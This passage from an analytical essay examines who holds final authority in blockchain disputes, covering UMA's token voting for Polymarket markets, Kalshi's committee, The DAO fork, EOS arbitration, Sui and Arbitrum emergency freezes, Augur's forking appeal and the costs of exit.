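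Polymarket can use sources other than UMA to resolve markets. Its list of contracts includes a program that accepts results from several reporting modules and passes on the final one. Markets on whether a price will go up or down already use a data feed from another company, Chainlink. These markets are resolved by comparing average prices at two fixed times, with no proposals or disputes.

OpenZeppelin also mentions that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can resolve a market directly. Polymarket had similar powers before. Nechepurenko found a manual-resolution function in the older contracts, and ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes an emergency power over markets with several possible winners, for use if UMA's answers contradict one another. These functions don't prove that Polymarket has ever overruled a vote, but token holders may have final authority only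 as long as Polymarket doesn't use them.

### The price of a false result

A token vote is safe from a buyer only if controlling it costs at least as much as a false result would pay. Liu and colleagues treat a vote as secure if αW ≥ π, where W is the dollar value of the tokens staked on the vote, α is the share an attacker needs, and π is the most the attacker could gain. With UMA's 65% threshold, a market in which a false result would pay $6.5 million needs at least $10 million of staked tokens.

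Four disputed markets show how much money can be involved. One asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States, and Liu and colleagues put its trading volume at about $7 million. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) gives more than $60 million for a market on a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy, and $237 million for one on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, covers the largest. Volume overstates the money that could be won because the same share can be traded many times, so the table also shows the stake needed if only a tenth of the volume could be won.

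| Market | Trading volume | Stake needed if a tenth was at risk | Stake needed if all of it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine minerals | $7 million | $1.1 million | $10.8 million |
| Strategy bitcoin sale | $60 million | $9.2 million | $92 million |
| Zelensky suit | $237 million | $36 million | $365 million |
| Iran peace | $345 million | $53 million | $531 million |

Liu and colleagues used actual prices and stakes from 3,029 challenged markets to compare the prize with the stake needed to control the vote. They took the prize to be the open interest, the value of the bets outstanding when someone challenged the proposal, and converted the voters' stakes into dollars at the UMA token's market price. The prize was larger than the stake needed in 24 markets (0.8%).

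That is a small share, but the test assumes that the attacker loses the whole stake. Under UMA's rules, only the minority is penalized, so a winning majority loses nothing. UMA relies instead on the expectation that a corrupt result would lower the value of the attacker's own tokens. If an attacker buys $6.5 million of tokens, swings a vote and sells them after the price has fallen by 20%, the attack costs $1.3 million and is profitable for any prize above that. Liu and colleagues add that a fall in the token's price is unrelated to the attacker's gain and does not compensate the traders who lost.

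The test also considers each market separately, although the same tokens can vote in several disputes. An attacker who would forfeit $6.5 million could profit from attacking two $4 million markets, but not one. But open interest usually overstates what an attacker could win, since an attacker rarely holds every winning share. Trying to buy most of the staked tokens would also push up their price. The 0.8% figure is therefore rough, and it is probably too low if UMA's price would recover quickly from a scandal.

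### Voters who have already bet

The formula describes an outsider who has to pay for control. A token holder who has already bet on the market needs no bribe.

A Wall Street Journal analysis published in May 2026 linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

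The true number of conflicts could be higher, because a voter can bet through an account that nobody has traced. But the one-in-five figure counts a voter with a few tokens and a $50 bet the same as one who could swing the result. It shows that conflicts of interest are common but doesn't measure how often they have changed a result.

Penalties do little to restrain a voter with a large bet. The Defiant describes a trader who bet $19,610, at roughly 11 cents a share, that Strategy had sold bitcoin in May, and who stood to receive about $200,000. Suppose a UMA voter had the same bet and $1 million in staked tokens, and that voting with the minority cost 0.1% of the stake. Voting in favor of the bet would risk $1,000, and would be worthwhile if the vote had more than a 0.5% chance of changing the result, whatever the voter believed about the sale.

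A prominent UMA voter known as "Scout" admitted to regularly voting on markets in which they held positions. UMA.rocks removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout told the Wall Street Journal that the only alternative to traders with a conflict was "morons with no conflict of interest". The argument has some merit, because reading the rules and the evidence takes time, and a person with money at stake has more reason to do it. But traders could contribute what they know to the debate on Discord and leave the voting to others. Enforcing that separation is the harder problem, since a ban on voting with an open bet would mostly catch people who bet and vote from the same wallet.

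Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming.

### Rewarding agreement

UMA penalises voters for disagreeing with the majority rather than for being wrong, because it has no independent record of the right answer. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 70% chance that Yes will win the vote and would lose $1,000 by ending up in the minority. Their expected loss is $300 if they vote Yes and $700 if they vote No, whichever answer is true.

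The rule works when the facts are plain, because each voter expects the others to choose the truth. A vote on a football score or a premature proposal is unlikely to go wrong. The rule fails when voters have reason to expect a false answer to win.

The clearest example of vote capture at Polymarket is its March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed Yes as the outcome, and the market settled as Yes despite challenges. One token holder reportedly cast about 25% of the votes. Polymarket called the episode an "unprecedented" governance attack, according to a news headline that Liu and colleagues cite.

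A holder with 25% could not have reached 65% alone. The other 40 points had to come from voters who had their own bets, misread the evidence, or expected Yes to win and did not want to be penalized for disagreeing. The secret ballot stops voters from copying a large holder's vote directly, but they can still read that holder's arguments on Discord beforehand.

Concentrated voting power makes this kind of coordination easier. In the Iran market, nine holders controlled half the voting power, according to Dina. If they agreed, they would need only another 15% of the voting power to win, and any group with more than 35% could block every answer it disliked. The traders who lost on Ukraine minerals could not appeal to anyone above the voters, because in UMA's system the winning vote defines the correct answer. Without a fork, they could only complain or go to court.

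### Who decides what a question means

The other three disputes were mainly about what words meant. Traders agreed on what Zelensky had worn but not on whether it was a suit, and the market resolved No. The Iran market's rules called for a "permanent" end to hostilities, whereas the deal that Washington and Tehran announced in June 2026 was only an interim one, meant to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Even an honest voter could have found either question hard to answer.

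Polymarket gave voters an interpretation in the market on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. On June 1, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. Versions of the market with later deadlines resolved Yes without a dispute, so hardly anyone doubted the sale. The dispute was over whether a sale in May counted if the public learned of it in June.

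Traders challenged two proposed No answers, which sent the market to a vote. Polymarket then posted a bulletin telling voters that nothing had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe. It added, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify."

That reading is practical, since a market that waits for late evidence may never close. But the question was when Strategy sold, and a trader could reasonably have bought Yes on that basis. The Defiant reports that Polymarket could not override the vote. It had little need to, because a voter who wants to be in the majority has good reason to follow the one statement that every other voter has read. The market resolved No, and traders sued Polymarket. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported in July on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

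Polymarket's documentation states that a clarification cannot change the fundamental intent of a question, but it names nobody to enforce that limit. In the Strategy dispute, the traders disagreed about the question's intent. OpenZeppelin describes clarifications under the new contracts as informational, yet assumes that UMA's voters will apply them immediately.

Official clarifications are rare, covering 1,350 questions in Nechepurenko's records, less than 1% of the total. Anyone can post an update to the older contracts' bulletin board, but voters are supposed to consider those from the question's creator. On most of Polymarket's contracts, the oracle request goes out when the market is set up, and the median wait for a first proposal was between two and nine days. Most official clarifications came between the request and the first proposal, so they generally changed or explained the rules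 while people were trading, before anyone had formally proposed an answer.

In 159 of the 1,711 matches between clarifications and requests (9%), the clarification came after a reset. Most resets follow a dispute, and by then it is usually obvious which traders would gain from each reading. Nechepurenko cautions that the timing does not show what effect the clarifications had. There is also no evidence that Polymarket had money on the Strategy market. Still, an interested party who could influence the person writing the clarification might be able to sway the outcome without holding any UMA tokens.

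UMA's voters can also choose "unknown", which pays both sides 50 cents a share. They chose it in 68 of the 3,323 votes that Liu and colleagues classified. Manipulating a vote to get this result can be profitable, even though it looks like a neutral answer to an ambiguous question. Yes shares in the Strategy market were trading at 12 cents during the dispute, so a 50–50 result would have quadrupled their value.

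A better protection would be to have someone outside Polymarket, who doesn't know who holds which bets, write any clarification issued after a dispute begins. If the wording supports two reasonable readings, that person would still have to choose one, and some traders would lose money on a rule they had not seen. Polymarket could make such cases rarer by stating in every market whether the event or its disclosure must happen by the deadline.

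### Limiting who may propose

UMA responded to earlier problems by restricting who could propose market resolutions. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that UMA's token holders approved the change in August 2025. The first list had 37 addresses, belonging to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. Others could ask someone on the list to propose an answer, and anyone could still dispute a proposed answer.

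The list was meant to stop inexperienced users from proposing answers too early, which could delay a market by up to four days. Critics saw it as a step towards centralisation and argued that clearer market rules would help more. Polymarket's documentation still states that anyone can propose. Nechepurenko did not determine whether each past request was open to anyone or limited to the list, and counted 87 proposing addresses in September 2025 on the contracts that could use the list.

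Traders disputed 144 of 55,132 first proposals (0.3%) on those contracts, compared with 1,438 of 101,293 (1.4%) on the three main older versions. The list may have reduced disputes, but the gap is weak evidence of this because the newer contracts covered different months and probably a different mix of questions.

Proposing also became concentrated, with one address making 66% of the proposals in September and 45% in November. This matters less than concentration among voters, because anyone with $750 can challenge a proposal. In November, 99.9% of first proposals in settled cases matched the final result.

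The list did not change who votes. The Strategy and Iran disputes came the following year, and Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025.

### Kalshi's committee and a reviewer above the vote

Kalshi, the exchange whose questions Kota used to test AI panels, decides outcomes itself, and an internal committee decides contested ones. *SoK*, a survey of prediction-market designs (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), classifies this as resolution by an arbiter. Kalshi handles disputes under rules it files with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator. The investor Nic Carter told the Wall Street Journal that Polymarket should take the same responsibility instead of leaving it to anonymous token holders.

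A committee's members are identifiable, so an exchange can forbid them to bet and dismiss them if they do. A regulator can also demand to know how they reached a decision. But the members depend on the exchange for their position, and the exchange writes the questions, so they may prefer a reading that hides a drafting mistake or pleases a large trading firm that brings in daily business. Liu and colleagues credit operator review with preventing manipulation, but that is true only if the operator is honest.

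Polymarket's 1,150 disputes amount to about eight a day, and many probably arose simply because someone proposed an outcome too early. A committee that spent an hour on each could handle a day's disputes in one working day, so cost is not a strong reason to prefer a token vote. Chepkova says one reason Polymarket chose it was that outsourcing disputes supported its argument that it was a decentralised offshore platform outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. Polymarket's American arm is now registered with the CFTC, but its international markets still use UMA.

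Software that replaced the voters would still need to interpret the terms of a market. Hyperliquid, a rival platform, settles its markets through validators that run automated newsfeed software. Such a system or an AI panel would still have had to decide whether a sale disclosed on June 1 counted for May.

Liu and colleagues propose keeping the token vote and adding a reviewer above it. Anyone who thinks a vote was corrupt could post a bond and appeal while the voters' stakes remained locked. If the reviewer found the answer objectively wrong, the voters who backed it would lose their stakes, which would compensate the traders they harmed. The payout would stand, so other traders would not have to wait for the review.

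The protocol would also require enough stake behind each vote to satisfy the security condition across all markets decided together, and would pay voters to take part. In simulations based on past disputes, a reward of about $120 per market was enough in 99% of the cases with sufficient stake, assuming checking the evidence cost each voter $1 on average. If checking cost $4, the required reward was about $480, still less than one forfeited $750 bond.

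The security proof assumes that someone appeals every corrupt result and that the reviewer always rules correctly. The reviewer would decide who keeps their stake, so traders with money on the outcome would have a reason to capture the reviewer too. In the Ukraine minerals case, even a moderately careful reviewer could have seen that no deal existed, and the voters behind the false result would have risked losing their stake. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets because there is no fair way to decide which voters to punish without a single correct answer. Their reviewer could not have resolved the Strategy dispute, where the bulletin's author had more influence than any one voter.

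## Emergency powers and forks in blockchain crises

The traders who lost on Polymarket's Ukraine minerals market could not appeal beyond UMA's voters, and no court could have reversed the payouts on the blockchain itself. But the people who run a blockchain can reverse a payment by changing its software. Some networks require most operators to agree to the change, while on others nine people can make it in an afternoon.

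### The DAO

In 2016 a group of Ethereum developers launched The DAO, an investment fund with a smart contract in place of managers. Buyers put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, according to Gemini's *DAO Hack Explained*. In return they got tokens that let them vote on what to fund. Anyone who disliked the choices could split off and take out a share of the ether.

The code for splitting off paid out the ether before it updated the holder's balance. Fortune (2026) compares this to a cash machine that hands over money before adjusting the account. A person would struggle to exploit that gap, but a program can request another withdrawal before the current one finishes. A program with a balance of 100 ether that made 30 requests before the first update would receive 3,000 ether. On June 17, 2016, an attacker used this flaw to take 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly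 $60 million.

The stolen ether went into a new fund whose code, copied from The DAO's, blocked withdrawals for several weeks, which gave the community time to choose a response. If it did nothing, the thief would keep the ether. In a soft fork, the miners, who at the time added new blocks to the chain, would refuse any transaction that moved it. Developers dropped that plan after researchers found that it would expose the network to a denial-of-service attack, according to an anonymous web page, *The DAO Hack (2016)*. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the rules that would move the ether into a refund contract. According to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*, opponents did not want to bail out one application at the expense of the network's founding principles, while supporters feared that such a large theft could ruin a young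 project.

On July 15 the Ethereum Foundation (2016) announced that an online poll, weighted by how much ether each voter held, would decide whether Geth, a widely used Ethereum program, followed the fork by default. The votes were counted at block 1,894,000, which at about 14 seconds a block was four days before the fork and only about a day after the announcement. Supporters won 87% of the vote, but only 5.5% of all ether took part, according to lecture slides by Osterrieder (2025). That means holders of about 4.8% of all ether approved the fork and holders of 0.7% opposed it. The poll wasn't binding, since operators could still choose the other setting, but anyone who installed the new version and kept the default would follow the fork.

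The fork took effect on July 20, 33 days after the theft. It moved about 12 million ether into the refund contract, including ether that friendly hackers had taken out to protect it. Roughly 85% of miners followed the fork, as Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed*. A minority kept running the old chain, where the theft was not reversed, as Ethereum Classic. By September that chain was worth $119 million and the thief held about $7 million of it, according to Fortune (2016). The fork reversed the theft only on the majority's chain, and the thief kept about 12% of what the stolen ether was originally worth.

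### Testing "code is law"

People who opposed the fork often said that "code is law". As an argument, it runs as follows:

1. Everyone who joined The DAO agreed that its code alone would set the terms.
2. The code allowed the attacker's withdrawals.
3. Whatever the agreed terms allow is legitimate.
4. Nobody was therefore entitled to take the ether back.

The first premise has some support, because The DAO's published terms gave the code priority over any plain-language description. But few buyers could have known what they were agreeing to. *The DAO hack* (Junion, 2021) begins with a Cornell computer science professor examining the code on June 13, four days before the attack. If experts were still working out what the code permitted, ordinary buyers had hardly consented to it.

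The second premise is true only if "allowed" means "did not prevent". Hart's game of scorer's discretion raises the same problem. If every result the code produces is correct by definition, the code cannot contain a bug, yet almost everyone said this code had one. They were comparing the code with its purpose, which was to pay each holder one share.

The third premise would also justify the fork, because the code allowed that too. Ethereum's software never obliged anyone to keep running the same version. An opponent of the fork must therefore argue separately that users should never rewrite a blockchain's past. A good reason for that rule is that if reversals depend on popular support, a victim with many influential friends can recover money that a lone victim cannot. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that wallets made by the company Parity depended on, locking up about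 514,000 ether. Ethereum did not fork to release it, although it was worth more than The DAO's loss had been.

The fork still seems defensible. Hardly anyone doubted who had put in the ether, the thief had not yet passed it to innocent buyers, and people who objected could keep using the old chain. The unequal treatment of later victims is a real drawback, though, and a poll representing 5.5% of the ether gave the fork little authority.

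### The EOS arbitration forum

The founders of EOS, a rival blockchain, tried to arrange for judges before disputes arose. The network went live in June 2018, after its developer, Block.one, raised about $4 billion. Token holders elected 21 block producers, who took turns adding blocks. An interim constitution sent disputes to the EOS Core Arbitration Forum, or ECAF.

On paper, ECAF had wide powers to hear claims for damages, order emergency freezes and deal with requests from foreign courts, according to CasperLabs. The community would appoint arbitrators by referendum, and any two of the producers, the community and ECAF could remove an arbitrator. The producers were supposed to do no more than carry out ECAF's decisions.

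The arrangement failed within days. On June 17, producers wanted to freeze accounts that they believed thieves controlled. ECAF refused to order the freeze because the community had not ratified the constitution, according to The Next Web. All 21 producers then reviewed the evidence themselves and froze the accounts anyway. In *An Explanation of the Emergency Actions Taken on 17 June 2018* (2018), EOS New York, one of the producers, recalled its promise to "abide by, follow, and enforce all arbitration decisions" but argued that no arbitration was under way. Neither ECAF nor the producers gave the account holders a hearing. The producers may well have stopped some thefts, but they took over the power to decide from ECAF, which was meant to check them.

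Five days later ECAF did issue an order, telling producers to block 27 accounts and promising to publish its reasons later, according to CoinDesk's *EOS' Blockchain Arbitrator Orders Freeze of 27 Accounts* (2018). CoinGeek reported that Sam Sapoznick had signed it as "Interim Emergency Arbitrator". The order reached producers through chat channels and was not listed on ECAF's website, according to *Arbitration Order #2018-06-22-AO-002* (2018). Producers therefore had no reliable way to tell a genuine order from a forged one.

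SiliconANGLE's *$4B EOS blockchain in chaos as community rebels against arbitration decision* (2018) describes the uproar over the order as a rebellion. Kevin Rose of EOS New York told CoinDesk (2018) that ECAF had to sort itself out. Block.one's technology chief, Dan Larimer, proposed that arbitrators rule only on what a piece of code was meant to do. In April 2019 the producers replaced the interim constitution with a user agreement that left ECAF out.

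Enforcement was also weak because each producer kept its own blacklist, and a frozen account could move its money as soon as one producer failed to apply the list. In February 2019, a producer that had just joined the top 21 had not loaded the blacklist, and about two million EOS left a blocked account. If each of 21 producers had a 99% chance of keeping its list up to date, all of them would do so only 81% of the time (0.99²¹).

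### Sui and the Cetus theft

On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The attacker had moved about $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators froze the other $162 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The validators did this without a vote, by ignoring transactions from two accounts. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators who hold more than two-thirds of the staked tokens, so validators with slightly more than a third can freeze an account by refusing to approve its transactions. A freeze is therefore much easier to maintain on Sui than on EOS, and also easier to misuse.

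To return the money, the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, then organized a vote at Cetus's request on a software upgrade that would take the funds from the hacker's accounts without the hacker's signature. People who had staked tokens could object by moving their stake to a validator who would vote no. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, according to a statement quoted in iTiger's *Sui community approves on-chain vote to recover funds* (2025).

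The organizers had scheduled a week for voting but closed it after two days, according to Jakobson in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*. So much stake had already been counted that the result could change only if validators switched sides, and five more days of argument probably would not have persuaded enough of them. ForkLog (2025) reported that the upgrade would send the money to a wallet that Cetus, the auditing firm OtterSec and the foundation controlled jointly. The foundation was also lending Cetus money to repay users, so it had an interest in the recovery it helped run.

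Some people objected to validators having any power to freeze funds, according to Coinlive. Unlike opponents of The DAO fork, they did not keep a rival chain going.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum One is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results on Ethereum. Holders of its ARB token, known together as the Arbitrum DAO, vote on upgrades. They also elect a 12-member Security Council, with six seats up for election every six months, according to BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026). Any nine council members can change the network's core contracts immediately, without a token-holder vote. The DAO's constitution requires the council to justify an emergency action afterwards, as it did in the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024).

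Much of this work is fixing software flaws. In October 2025 the council completed an emergency upgrade about two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation reported a bug, according to its notice *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). In May 2026 it took 66 hours to address a flaw that would have let anyone stop the DAO from carrying out upgrades, according to the notice of May 24, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The council could act more slowly that time because any attack would have had to wait seven days in a queue.

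In April 2026 the council used the same power to take ether from a thief. Over a weekend an attacker had stolen $292 million from Kelp DAO, a project that issues tokens backed by ether. On the Monday night the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). It temporarily replaced the contract that passes instructions from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could issue an instruction as if it came from the thief's address. The council used this version to move the ether to a locked address and restored the original contract in the same transaction. Only a vote of the Arbitrum DAO could release the money.

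Nobody outside the council could object until the freeze was over. In a reply to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), Robby Greenfield called the freeze the right decision but pointed out that the temporary function could impersonate any address. In another reply, a commenter complained that the council had published no criteria for using such a power. The thief had no good claim to the ether, but the council could next use such a power against someone whose guilt is less clear.

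Releasing the ether was much slower. A preliminary vote passed with 90.96% support, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Bankless counted a further 35 days of voting and waiting before the ether could move. People with unpaid American court judgments against North Korea also claimed the ether, because investigators suspected North Korean hackers of the theft. Their lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, served a restraining notice on the DAO by posting it in the DAO's forum. One reply in the *[Constitutional] AIP* thread argued that a thief acquires no title to stolen property, so North Korea had nothing for its creditors to take.

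The court allowed the DAO to vote on sending the ether to Aave LLC, a company connected with one of the lending platforms that the theft had hurt. The restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's post in the thread, *[Constitutional] AIP*. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP* amended their proposal to match. The governance team of L2BEAT, a research group that votes in the DAO, replied in *[Constitutional] AIP* that the court had not compelled the DAO to choose this route. That is true, but the court had reserved the decision about who owned the ether for itself. A nine-person council could stop the thief and token holders could move the ether, but neither had final authority over who should keep it.

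The council's latest emergency action came on October 30, 2026, after thieves stole about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance. Tether and Circle, which issue tokens backed by dollars, blocked some of the stolen balances within an hour. Together with the council, they froze about 44% of the total, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). The council accounted for a small share of this, moving about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB with the method it had used in April (Basis Desk, *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds*, 2026). Brooks (2026) reports in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* that nine members approved. The contracts require only nine approvals, so the other three members may not have objected.

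Binance asked the DAO to return the assets and estimated that the process would take 49 days. It also offered to cover council members' legal costs without limit, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). By December 2, holders of 160.6 million ARB had voted in favour, above the quorum of 150 million. Voting was due to close two days later, followed by a delay of at least 18 days, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

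The stolen ARB could have become votes in the same system. If the thief had kept 74.6 million ARB and delegated them, those tokens would have made up half of that quorum, so freezing them protected the DAO's vote as well as Binance's money.

A court in Abu Dhabi was handling the wider theft. Binance's lawyers told the court on December 1 that they had an agreement in principle with the Arbitrum Foundation, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). They had notified tens of thousands of wallets by sending each a zero-value transaction with a message in English, Korean and Chinese. All but ten wallets received it. This was better notice than the council gave anyone, though it came weeks after the freezes. The judge ordered that recovered assets stay separate from Binance's own until someone settles who owns them.

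### Nine votes out of twelve

A threshold sets two limits at once. Nine members of Arbitrum's council can misuse its emergency power, and four can block it, because only eight would remain. Some members may also be asleep, travelling or ill. If each is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others, the council can act when no more than three are missing. The chance of that is

0.9¹² + 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹ + 66 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁰ + 220 × 0.1³ × 0.9⁹ ≈ 97.4%.

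Changing the threshold trades protection against misuse for the ability to act.

| Votes needed out of 12 | Members who can block | Chance of acting if each is reachable 90% of the time | Chance if each is reachable 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 9 | 4 | 97% | 49% |
| 11 | 2 | 66% | 9% |
| 12 | 1 | 28% | 1% |

A council with a high approval threshold needs members who can be reached reliably. If each member were available 70% of the time, a council that required nine approvals would be unable to act in about half of all emergencies.

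The assumption that council members act independently is weak, as it was for Kota's panel of AI models. If three companies each employ three members, three employers could in effect supply the nine votes. If four members live in one country and a court order there forbids them to act, the council can do nothing while they obey, however easy they are to reach. Binance's offer to cover legal costs suggests that members take such risks seriously. An operator who sets up a council should therefore consider how many employers and countries are represented, as well as how many members there are.

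### Delay, narrow scope and expiry

A delay gives people time to check a decision, challenge it or leave. In the Kelp case, a delegate noticed that the release transaction was 0.05 ether short of the amount in the proposal. The difference turned out to be a transaction fee of about $100, but the same check could have caught a wrong address. A delay also gives thieves time to move funds. The Cetus attacker moved $61 million before the freeze, and a week's notice would have let the attacker move the rest.

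It makes sense to let a small group freeze money quickly but require a slower vote to send it anywhere. Arbitrum's council followed that pattern in April and October, but only by choice, since the same temporary code could have sent the ether to a member's own wallet.

A narrower power would let nine council members freeze an address but not empty it. Those nine could remove this limit if they could also replace the contract that contains it. To prevent that, the DAO would have to require a vote or a long delay for upgrades, and the council could then no longer fix a dangerous bug in two hours. One compromise is to keep the fast upgrade power and publish the cases in which the council may use it on someone's money. Nine dishonest members could still ignore the policy, but honest members would know when to refuse. One delegate in the Kelp vote asked for a standing policy of this kind.

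An expiry date stops an emergency measure from becoming permanent through inaction. For example, a freeze could lapse unless the DAO confirms it. The freeze has to last long enough for the DAO to decide, because one that lapsed after 30 days would return the money to the thief before a 49-day process had finished. The DAO could avoid this by holding a quick vote to confirm the freeze and a slower one on who gets the money. It could also make the council's power expire unless token holders renew it every year or two.

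### Augur's fork as a last appeal

The DAO's fork was improvised, whereas Augur, a prediction market on Ethereum, built a fork into its rules as the highest level of appeal. According to its white paper, holders of a token called REP report what happened, and anyone can dispute a report by staking REP on a different outcome. This stake, called a bond, must be large enough to give that outcome two-thirds of all the REP staked, including the bond itself. If the first report has one token behind it, the next bonds are 2, 3, 6 and 12 tokens, doubling from there.

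A bond of at least 2.5% of all REP, or about 275,000 tokens, triggers a fork. If the stakes started at a single token, the 19th dispute would reach that size. Augur then splits into several "universes", one for each possible outcome. In a dispute over whether Ukraine agreed to a minerals deal, for example, one universe would record that it did and another that it did not. Holders have up to 60 days to move their REP into one of these universes, and they cannot move it back. In Augur's second version, holders who do not choose lose the use of their tokens. The universe that receives the most REP determines the payout, and other unsettled markets wait until the fork is over.

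An attacker with more than half of the REP can still win, but traders who want honest results have no reason to use a universe in which a false answer won. If they move to an honest one, the attacker's tokens become almost worthless. If all REP were worth $100 million, forcing a false result would take more than $50 million of tokens, so the attack would lose money unless the attacker stood to gain more than that. A winning attacker on UMA, by contrast, keeps the tokens.

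This protection depends on traders agreeing about which answer was false. They would probably agree about the minerals deal. On the question of Zelensky's suit, honest people might split between the two universes, and the fork would divide the community without punishing anyone who had lied. The system can also fail if people have bet on the same question elsewhere, because an attacker might lose $50 million of REP on Augur but win $80 million on another exchange that copies its results.

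A fork is also too disruptive for everyday use, since every holder has to deal with one disputed question. The doubling bonds keep most questions from reaching a fork, but they also mean that a trader with a $500 grievance must find many wealthy allies to reach this last appeal.

### Buterin's case against rescue by fork

Seven years after The DAO, Buterin warned against treating Ethereum itself as a court of last appeal. In his 2023 essay *Don't overload Ethereum's consensus*, he accepts that validators may use their staked ether to secure other projects, as long as any losses stay within those projects. He objects to projects that rely on the whole community to fork Ethereum if something goes wrong.

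He argues that a blockchain's operators normally have to agree on whether transactions follow the rules and in what order they came, which anyone can verify by running the software. A rescue requires them to judge facts outside the chain. For example, validators might report exchange rates, with the community promising to fork away from any majority that lied. In a country with an official rate and a street rate, people could honestly disagree about which was true. A political quarrel could then split the blockchain, affecting the money of people who had never used the exchange-rate service. Each rescue would also encourage the next large project to expect one.

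Buterin had backed The DAO's fork, so critics could fairly ask why later victims deserve less. The best answer is that a split would now harm many more bystanders because Ethereum supports far more applications, which makes restraint wiser but no fairer to the victims.

A promise never to fork may also be hard to believe. If a bug locked up a third of all ether, most holders might want a rescue whatever they had said before. Rules agreed in advance, such as a minimum turnout and a month of debate, could then be safer than another improvised poll. But every project would learn from published rules that a rescue is possible, the expectation Buterin wants to avoid.

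A third objection is that someone still has to handle emergencies. If Ethereum as a whole won't, smaller bodies such as Arbitrum's council will, and nine people are easier to capture than a whole community. Buterin's approach carries that risk but limits the damage, because a captured council can harm only its network's users. This seems the better trade-off for most disputes, provided those users can leave the network.

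### What users would need to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Exit can restrain even a final authority, because an authority without users has little left to decide. How well exit works depends on what people lose by leaving.

Suppose a seller earns $5,000 a month on the data marketplace, whose panel has started to favour buyers unfairly. The bad rulings cost the seller $500 a month. If the seller moves to a rival and leaves its ratings behind, it expects to lose half its income for six months, or $15,000. Leaving would take 30 months to pay off, so the seller will probably stay. If it could take its ratings along and lost half its income for only one month, leaving would pay off in five months. The marketplace would then have to treat sellers better to keep them.

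Users of an AI system would first need portable records. For the seller, these include past listings, sales, ratings and rulings, in a format that another marketplace can read. The old marketplace should sign them cryptographically when it creates them, since it might refuse to vouch for them once the seller decides to leave. Dispute records also contain the other party's information, so the export may have to omit some of it.

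Identity raises a similar problem. If the marketplace issues an agent's account, it can close the account and leave the agent unable to prove its record elsewhere. An agent whose owner holds its cryptographic key can sign in at the new marketplace and prove that the old ratings belong to it. Bad ratings would also follow a dishonest seller, unless the new marketplace lets it start again with another key.

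When a marketplace splits, money is the hardest part to move. Everyone who held ether when Ethereum split had coins on both chains, but $2,000 in a marketplace's escrow would still be only $2,000 after a split. If the marketplace holds the money, it can make people stay by refusing to release it. A separate payment company could hold it instead, but that company would then decide which marketplace's rulings to honour. Tether and Circle have the same power over a blockchain split, because they can choose which copy of their tokens to redeem for dollars.

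Exit also does little for someone already in a dispute. The buyer of the dataset cannot take the case to a new panel if the seller prefers the old one. The escrow terms should therefore specify, before any sale, who decides any case still open if the marketplace splits. Hirschman also noted that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so those who stay lose their best critics. If the large sellers move and the small ones can't, the panel's remaining users may be worse off.

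## When the final decider is missing or deadlocked

A buyer who challenges the $2,000 ruling may have nobody to hear the challenge. The reviewer may have resigned, or the marketplace may have let its contract with an outside body lapse. A vacancy differs from an error because nobody has decided anything, and from capture because there is nobody to influence. The default outcome applies when there is a vacancy, and also when there is a deadlock, in which the deciders are present but cannot reach the required majority.

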